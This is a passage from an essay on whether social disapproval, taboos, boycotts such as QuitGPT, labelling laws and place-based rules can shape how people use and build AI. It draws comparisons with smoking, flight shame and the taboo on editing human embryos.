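A smoker usually has non-smokers nearby who can see and smell the cigarette and object on the spot. But most people who see a passenger board a plane are flying too, and colleagues and neighbours usually learn of the trip only if the passenger mentions it. Some employers got around this with rules that don't depend on shame. The Swedish bank Klarna, for example, banned staff flights within Europe.

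Smoke also has identifiable victims, as smart glasses sometimes do when they film bystanders. In the UC San Diego data, support for restrictions was strongest for hospitals and playgrounds, where the people breathing the smoke are patients and children. That is a correlation, but it fits the Californian strategy of putting bar workers on television. The harm from a flight to Spain is spread over the whole world and many decades, so nobody can identify anyone it hurt.

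The law did much more against smoking than against flying. In California, the campaign built public support for the ban, which then made bar staff responsible for enforcing the norm. Sweden added a modest charge to plane tickets but didn't restrict where people could fly. The evidence for legal measures is also somewhat stronger than for social disapproval. Researchers can compare the change in smoking after one state raises its tobacco tax with the change in states that don't, which is a better test of cause and effect than asking smokers how embarrassed they feel.

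Whether people had alternatives probably affected where flying fell. Passenger numbers dropped on routes from Stockholm to Gothenburg, Malmö and Sundsvall, where trains and buses compete with planes, while travelers to Thailand have no convenient train. The willingness survey had the same pattern. This doesn't prove that people switched to trains or buses, because those routes had already lost passengers in 2018, and many people in another travel agency's survey said trains took too long or were hard to book. Smokers could turn to nicotine gum and later to e-cigarettes, but giving up an addiction is still harder than giving up a weekend trip.

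Duration may matter more than any of these. The US adult smoking rate fell by an average of about 2.5% of its level each year from 1965 to 2024. Swedish air passenger numbers fell faster in 2019, by 4%, although a share of people and a number of journeys aren't quite comparable. But smoking kept falling for almost six decades, through changes of government and heavy lobbying. Flight shame had about two years before the pandemic, which is too short to tell whether it would have lasted. With only two cases that differ in all these respects, nobody can say how much each condition contributed.

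## Norms as a deliberate tool of AI governance

Health officials deliberately used disapproval of smoking alongside taxes and indoor bans. Critics of AI have begun to use disapproval too, mostly without taxes or bans. Legal scholars worked out in the 1990s how norms combine with other ways of changing behaviour, and their work helps show what such campaigns can achieve.

### Law, norms, markets and architecture

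In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig described four things that regulate behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture, meaning how people have built the physical or digital world. In his example of smoking, the law bans sales to children, and a norm tells a passenger to ask before lighting up in someone else's car. Price limits how many cigarettes people buy. A cigarette's design also limits where people can smoke it, because one with a strong smell is welcome in fewer places.

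Law can also work through markets, architecture and norms. A tax raises the price, a safety standard can force a change of design, and a publicity campaign can change the norm. Lessig was uneasy about this indirect approach, because a government that gets others to do its regulating can escape the blame.

In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called people who try to change norms "norm entrepreneurs". They publicise a complaint that many people hold privately and gather allies, so that each of them risks less by defying the old norm. Others may then join in quickly, as in Granovetter's crowd. Sunstein thought governments could do this too, partly because they can use a law to express what is acceptable even if they barely enforce it. The Harvard student who called for a culture of AI shame and the mathematicians who drafted the Leiden Declaration were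 both trying to be norm entrepreneurs.

Richard McAdams, also a legal scholar, argued in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997) that people enforce norms because everyone wants to be well thought of and thinking badly of someone takes no effort. On his account, a norm can arise when most of a group agree that an act deserves disapproval, there is some risk that others will detect it, and people in the group know both of these things. A government can sometimes supply a missing condition by publishing a poll that shows people they agree, or by requiring a label that makes the act easier to detect.

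People will pay to express disapproval of AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) asked British workers to count emojis in five crowded grids and offered a 20p bonus for each correct count. Some workers could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. The researchers then gave 491 other British adults 40p each to keep or to spend on reducing the workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and the spender got nothing for it. On average, participants spent about 7p to destroy 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model on every grid.

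Part of the 36% may be spite, since some people in games like this destroy money for no obvious reason. But spite wouldn't explain why the destruction rose steadily with the number of grids on which a worker had used the model. Poor work can't explain it either, because every worker being judged had a perfect score. The task had no purpose except effort, though, and people may be more forgiving when a chatbot helps to produce something useful.

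### The argument over shaming AI users

Sarkar, who co-wrote the interview study of workers who hide their AI use, thinks this kind of disapproval mostly protects the people who express it. In *AI Could Have Written This* (2025), he sorts it by whether the AI use is confirmed, suspected or known to be absent, and by whether the critic attacks the person or the work. An editor who tells a writer that her unaided article reads like ChatGPT is using what he calls a slur. He allows that AI may harm people, produce poor work or be incapable of creativity, as critics usually say. But he argues that they are motivated by protecting their position, which they owe to an expensive education. AI lets people without one do passable knowledge work, so knowledge workers use shame to keep them out. He compares this to sumptuary laws, which restricted who could wear fine clothes.

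The emoji experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. The sample was representative of the British public, and the task, counting frogs in a grid, had no bearing on anyone's professional standing, yet people paid to punish those who had used the model. A belief that rewards should go to effort would be enough to explain this. Sarkar could reply that this belief suits people whose effort has already been rewarded. His account may still explain who does the shaming in a law firm or a university better than it explains why ordinary people dislike AI shortcuts.

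In *Against AI-shaming* (November 2026), Lessig criticises the shaming of people who write with AI as inconsistent, though he doesn't write with it himself. He says that important people constantly have others write for them, and that everybody knows this and has adapted. He asks why ordinary people don't "get the same privilege", and argues that if a culture is going to shame the relatively powerless for using AI, it should also shame the relatively powerful for using staff. Willison (2026) reproduces the central passage in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*.

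The comparison works best where readers already know about the help. People don't usually feel cheated when they learn that a president has speechwriters, but a friend who receives a condolence letter assumes the sender wrote it, and a tutor assumes the same of a student's essay. Lessig's point could therefore lead either to more tolerance of chatbots or to more candour about staff. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) argues for more candour as part of a set of rules for journalism, and thinks the work of editors and ghostwriters should be disclosed too. Lessig has since discussed the rise of judicial opinions written by AI in *Against AI-Shaming v2*. These opinions are a hard case for anyone who objects only to AI, because American judges have long had clerks draft their opinions.

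Dash instead objects that shaming users doesn't work. He dislikes the big AI companies and doesn't mind people being angry at them. But he recalls that critics of social networks spent years trying to shame people off Facebook, and that some users are now half-embarrassed to be there and stay anyway. The #DeleteUber campaign briefly frightened Uber's management, then the company adapted and most people forgot about it. According to Dash, technology investors have already accounted for shame in their plans, and a company loses nothing when an embarrassed customer keeps paying. He wants critics to offer people better tools that their users own.

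Most of the evidence on chatbots fits Dash's view that shame makes people quieter about using them. That view fits less well where use is hard to hide or where fans can punish a studio, as Larian found with its concept art.

### Two defences of stigma

*AI Needs Shame, Not Taste* (2026), by a marketing worker tired of decks and emails that their senders hadn't read, is the most direct defence of shame. It relies on research by evolutionary psychologists who think shame evolved to warn people when an act would lower them in others' eyes. Someone about to send a lazy report used to imagine the reader's reaction and reconsider. With a chatbot, the sender never quite feels like the author. The workplace experiments found that the reader still thinks less of the sender, but the sender doesn't hear about it.

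That point is useful because a sanction can't change the behaviour of someone who doesn't know about it. A colleague who says "I'd rather have had two lines from you" may do more good than one who quietly gives a lower rating. But the essay doesn't mention that an embarrassed sender can also respond by disguising the text better. The Handbasket's *Hating AI is good, actually*, a May 2026 polemic in favour of shunning AI, describes people on LinkedIn mocking the telltale signs of machine writing. The writer at first found this hopeful, then decided that the people mocking it were annoyed at the sloppiness and didn't object to AI use that went unnoticed.

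*A case for AI taboos* makes a better argument, because it does not depend on making AI users feel bad about themselves. It starts with a familiar type of person who knows the dangers of AI and is sure of being too careful to fall for them, but who looks to everyone else much like other heavy users. The volunteers who donated their chat logs to researchers had the same blind spot about letting AI make decisions for them. People can't rely on their own judgement to guard against weaknesses they can't see, so cultures adopt crude rules that forbid behaviour well before it becomes dangerous. Swimming pools, for example, ban everyone from running, although most people who run beside a pool come to no harm.

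The essay proposes five taboos, tentatively:

- Don't pass on raw AI output.
- Don't ask for more attention than you have given.
- Don't give bots names like people's.
- Don't promote a project until at least one other human has joined it.
- Don't require workers or students to automate their work.

It argues that breaking a taboo must carry a penalty, though the penalty can be moderate and kind. In one example, a young developer asked a senior colleague for feedback, and the colleague pasted a chatbot's answer into the reply. The developer had already asked a chatbot and wanted a person's judgement.

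The five rules come close to meeting McAdams's conditions because none forbids private use and violations of most of them are visible. The rule on raw output works even with some evasion, since someone who edits the text to hide its origin still has to read it, which is much of the rule's purpose. The weak point is who decides what the rules forbid. The writer admits being unsure whether to endorse the list, and a taboo adopted by accident could easily be worse.

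Other critics of AI try not to blame users. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, say that they are criticizing the systems and the companies, but that users too often hear this as an accusation of being bad people. In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna also recommend what they call "ridicule as praxis", aimed at the industry's claims about its products. A user who likes a product may still feel a little foolish on hearing it called a worthless fraud.

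### QuitGPT

The biggest organised attempt to turn disapproval into lost customers was QuitGPT, a 2026 campaign to get people to cancel or delete ChatGPT. By 19 February it had support from Hollywood and academia, and a post by the actor Mark Ruffalo had more than 40 million views (fnnews, 2026). Ruffalo objected that OpenAI's president was a major donor to Donald Trump and that the company's technology helped the immigration authorities. On 27 February Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of opening the way to mass surveillance and "killer robots" (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive said the contract included technical safeguards. Protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's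 Pentagon deal*, 2026).

Figures for the #QuitGPT boycott came mostly from the campaign and its admirers. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) gave one estimate, and by 9 March *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (2026) put the number at more than 2.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many of those people left or whether they stayed away. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did reach first place in Apple's App Store, and a ranking is harder to fake than a pledge.

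Even a large exodus of ordinary users wouldn't have cost OpenAI much. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* assumed that 10 million people left and that 5% of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, against a revenue target of about $30 billion for the year. This estimate depends heavily on the 5% figure, which is roughly the share of all users who pay. A campaign that asks people to cancel subscriptions probably attracts a higher share of paying users.

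| Share of 10 million leavers who paid $20 a month | Lost revenue over a year | Share of a $30 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | $480 million | 1.6% |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | 4% |

The bottom row is hard to reach because few people pay for AI. A study of American card payments by Mark Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026 (Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The data covered 174 million people and showed that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year (Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). These figures suggest that OpenAI loses about half of its roughly 50 million subscribers a year, or some two million a month, without any boycott. Even if all 700,000 boycotters had been subscribers, they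 would amount to about ten days of normal cancellations.

Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February, before the Pentagon deal, that Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT and that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the competition in December. A fall in ChatGPT's share in March would therefore have had at least two causes.

QuitGPT encouraged people to switch to Claude, Gemini and open-source models, not to give up AI. Americans' use of generative AI kept rising while the boycott was at its loudest. The campaign may have signaled to AI companies that some customers will punish a particular decision and reward a rival for making the opposite one. In June the campaign was still active and had turned its attention to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public (Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

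### Disclosure and labels

Governments have so far preferred labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and makers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must say so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. China's rules, in effect since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check posts and label as suspected AI content any that show signs of AI but carry no mark or declaration.

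In McAdams's terms, a label raises the chance of detection. It also gives a reader or buyer information, which is a good reason to use it regardless of its effect on norms. The side effect is a penalty for honesty, since experiments have shown that people trust colleagues less after they disclose AI use. Niszczota and Grützner found that people who report no AI use can also be distrusted. Some workers in their study reported their own use, while software recorded the use of others. Participants punished workers who reported no use more than those recorded as using none, because they suspected a lie. However, they punished workers who admitted to heavy use slightly less than those recorded as heavy users.

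A penalty for hiding AI use deters workers less than one might hope. In the earlier model, a worker loses *d* by disclosing and *e* by being exposed, so hiding is better when the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. A fine *f* for failing to disclose lowers that threshold to *d*/(*e* + *f*). If the loss from exposure is twice the loss from disclosure, a fine equal to the loss from exposure lowers the threshold from one half to one quarter. The chance of exposure for a short, edited email will usually be below both thresholds, so the worker still expects to lose less by hiding.

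Marks that the software adds automatically, a form of regulation by architecture, are more promising because the user doesn't have to choose between honesty and reputation. They work better for pictures and audio than for text, which people can retype or paraphrase. Article 50 also doesn't require people to disclose most of the uses that get them into trouble with colleagues. Its disclosure duty for AI text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a farewell note to a retiring colleague doesn't have to disclose it, although the chatbot's maker must still mark the text so that software can detect it.

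China's "suspected" label is an official version of what Sarkar calls an allegation, and a mistaken one implicates someone who did not use AI. Labelling only some content can also make unlabelled content seem more credible. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. People who carefully conceal their AI use might benefit in the same way.

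### Rules of place

A place-based rule bans a technology in one setting without restricting it elsewhere. Pubs and theatres have done this with smart glasses, and indoor smoking bans are the most successful precedent. Such a rule spares customers a confrontation. It also carries only mild disapproval, since being told to put a device away in a theatre is not a judgment of someone's character.

The drawback is that people may use the device somewhere else. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared English secondary schools that restricted phones with schools that allowed them. Pupils in the restrictive schools spent less time on their phones during the school day, but the researchers found no evidence that they spent less time on them overall or had better mental wellbeing. The schools weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

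Whether moving the use elsewhere counts as failure depends on the rule's aim. It solves the problem if the harm is to other people in the room, as with a hidden camera in a changing room, but not if the worry is what a chatbot does to its user, who can continue the conversation in the bedroom. Rules about where people can use AI also need something that staff can see. They suit glasses and dictation, and they can keep chatbots out of an exam hall, but a theatre has neither a way nor a reason to stop someone from confiding in a companion app during the interval.

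### Correcting false beliefs

Telling people what others actually do or think can correct their misperceptions. The best-known success is from Saudi Arabia, where Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, and 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the other men. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

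Telling people what others do can also backfire. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) told Californian households how much energy their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more. Adding a smiling face to the light users' message, to show approval, removed the increase. Information about what others do can move everyone towards the average unless it also shows what others approve of.

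For AI, this tool mostly works against stigma. If a university announces that nine in ten of its students use AI, those who are ashamed of asking it for an explanation may feel relieved, and those who don't use it may conclude that they are falling behind. Similarly, the parents who heard that most teenagers had an AI subscription were willing to pay more for their own child's. It would be safer to tell students that most of their classmates write their own essays, which would support a norm that the university wants. Dartmouth students seem to have greatly overestimated how many of their peers drafted essays with AI. The message would probably be accurate even if some students answered surveys dishonestly. It has to be true, though, and the university can't know that if many students lie.

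### Who pays and who decides

Shaming people for using AI harms some more than others. According to Loughborough University's blog, AI can be especially helpful to people who work in an additional language or who need support with planning and organisation. A native speaker with a good memory can decline that help without losing anything, and look principled for doing so. Saravi (2026), in *AI shaming is not AI literacy*, adds that ridicule discourages people from disclosing their use, so teachers lose the chance to discuss whether it was sensible.

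False accusations also fall unevenly. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran essays by Chinese candidates for an English test through seven AI detectors, which on average flagged 61% of them as machine-written. The detectors made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Detectors have changed since, but a reader who relies on instinct may make the same mistake, because plain vocabulary and regular sentences are common in both second-language and chatbot writing.

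Bender and Muldowney answer part of this. They accept that the needs are real but deny that AI is a good solution or worth its drawbacks, and they complain that anyone who says so is accused of not caring. That is a fair reply to a company that uses disabled people in its advertising, but less of an answer to a dyslexic employee who has to send an email by noon and can't wait for a better remedy. People can criticise the product without thinking less of the employee for using it.

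In offices, seniority gives some protection. Senior leaders use AI more often than their staff do, and the developer in *A case for AI taboos* was in no position to reproach a superior for pasting in a chatbot's answer. But in late October 2026 the provost of Dartmouth College resigned after critics said he had relied too much on AI in recent publications and hadn't properly disclosed it. He denies this and says he didn't get an adequate chance to respond. Palfrey (2026, *Academic Writing and AI*) takes no side on the merits but approves of Dartmouth's decision to publish its report, which lets readers judge for themselves. Few people accused of using AI get a published report or any hearing.

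*Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) distinguishes norms set by formal authorities, norms shaped by informal institutions, and norms that emerge from the bottom up. Formal authorities such as parliaments are slow. Institutions can write rules that make little sense. Tofel's example is the Financial Times, which put a note on an article by a Harvard professor because he had used AI to condense his own work. Nobody is responsible for norms that emerge from the bottom up, so people who object have no one to complain to. Rules are probably most likely to be fair to the people they burden when those people help write them, and Hamilton and colleagues advised teachers to write rules with their students.

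### Why disapproval of users hardly reaches developers

Someone who stops using a chatbot out of embarrassment has almost no influence on how the next model is trained. The company has already built the current model, and much of the money for the next one comes from investors. In February, QuitGPT's supporters argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because it spent more than it earned, but investors were covering the gap and betting on future revenue from businesses and governments as well as consumers.

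The norms also target the wrong things. People disapprove of lazy emails, fake art and secret filming, but they can't see how carefully a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, so McAdams's second condition, a risk of detection, fails almost completely. Tech Policy Press makes a related complaint that figures for electricity use per query make energy consumption look like the user's responsibility, while the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that encourage more queries.

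Competition weakens even a well-aimed boycott. Cecile (2026), a programmer who expects AI to do terrible harm, thinks critics can't boycott it out of existence (*AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*). QuitGPT's own advice illustrates why, since people who left ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini moved to another company that trains advanced models. Switching can influence what a company agrees to sell to the Pentagon, but it does little to slow AI development.

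Disapproval has more force when it comes from people a company needs. In *Is Shame Necessary?* (2015), the social scientist Jennifer Jacquet lists conditions for effective shaming, including that the audience should be affected by the offence, the offender should care what the audience thinks, and the shaming should be directed where it can do the most good. A researcher who refuses to work on a project can meet all three conditions, unlike a stranger who sneers at a student for using a chatbot.

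In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had influence because Google had to recruit from a small pool of researchers who talked to one another, and they knew about the work because they were at the company. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons. A norm that depends on scarce staff lasts as long as enough of those staff care about it and rivals don't profit by ignoring it.

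Unions can write such objections into contracts. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Hanna says collective bargaining has produced some of the most effective control of AI in places without regulation, including the United States. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in film and television scripts after a 148-day strike in 2023, and staff at the publisher Ziff Davis and the news service Law360 have contract terms on AI. Hanna adds that few American workers belong to a union. These contracts govern how employers use AI, but have little effect on how laboratories build it.

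Investors may respond to disapproval when they think it will cost them money. A company preparing to sell shares has more reason than usual to avoid a scandal, which is presumably why QuitGPT kept up its campaign as OpenAI's plans for a share sale developed. An investor who expects the disapproval to pass will treat a boycott as a cost of doing business, as Dash describes.

Voters can support inspections of AI laboratories without seeing inside them. The Handbasket describes graduates in May 2026 booing Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he told them to get on the AI rocket ship, and argues that people who loathe AI are a constituency that deserves attention. Character.AI's users kept chatting despite years of mockery, but lawmakers and lawsuits got teenagers off its open-ended chat. Public opinion against smoking also worked partly by making taxes and bans easier to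 pass. However, legislators may respond to what voters can see, and pass strict rules on chatbots for children but none on testing.

Shaming AI developers can discourage openness, much as penalising workers who disclose their AI use does. A company that publishes a worrying test result gives critics material they wouldn't have if it had never run the test. If headlines are as harsh about candour as about misconduct, companies have a reason to test less thoroughly. Critics could avoid this by reserving their harshest treatment for companies that don't test or don't publish.

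### The taboo on editing embryos

Scientists have a norm against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo, which would pass the changes on to later generations. This norm has kept the technology largely out of use. At an international summit in Washington in 2015, the organisers called it irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

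In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work almost at once, and his university dismissed him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made the practice a specific crime. The only other such birth announced since then with convincing evidence is that of a third child from He's own project.

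The taboo also led to concealment. He Jiankui worked largely in secret, and several American scientists who knew of his plans didn't raise the alarm publicly. Like chatbot users, he could hide what he was doing for a while, but the work eventually became public because it produced children and he wanted credit for it.

The norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has had advantages that norms on advanced AI lack. It is clear when someone has broken it, whereas there is no comparable moment at which an AI model becomes dangerous. Editing embryos for pregnancy requires a fertility clinic, trained embryologists and willing parents, and many countries ban it. Until recently it also promised little profit, because couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having embryos tested and choosing among them. AI companies, by contrast, are competing for very large revenues,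 and many governments want them to hurry.

Advanced AI development is more like embryology in some respects. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need specialised chips and compete for the same staff. A norm among their researchers, for example against training a model past a certain level of ability without outside testing, would apply to a group small enough for its members to know one another's work. But they would first have to agree on that level, which would be harder than agreeing on the line embryologists chose.

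Investors are now testing the embryo taboo as well. In 2025 several American start-ups openly raised funds to work towards editing embryos for birth.
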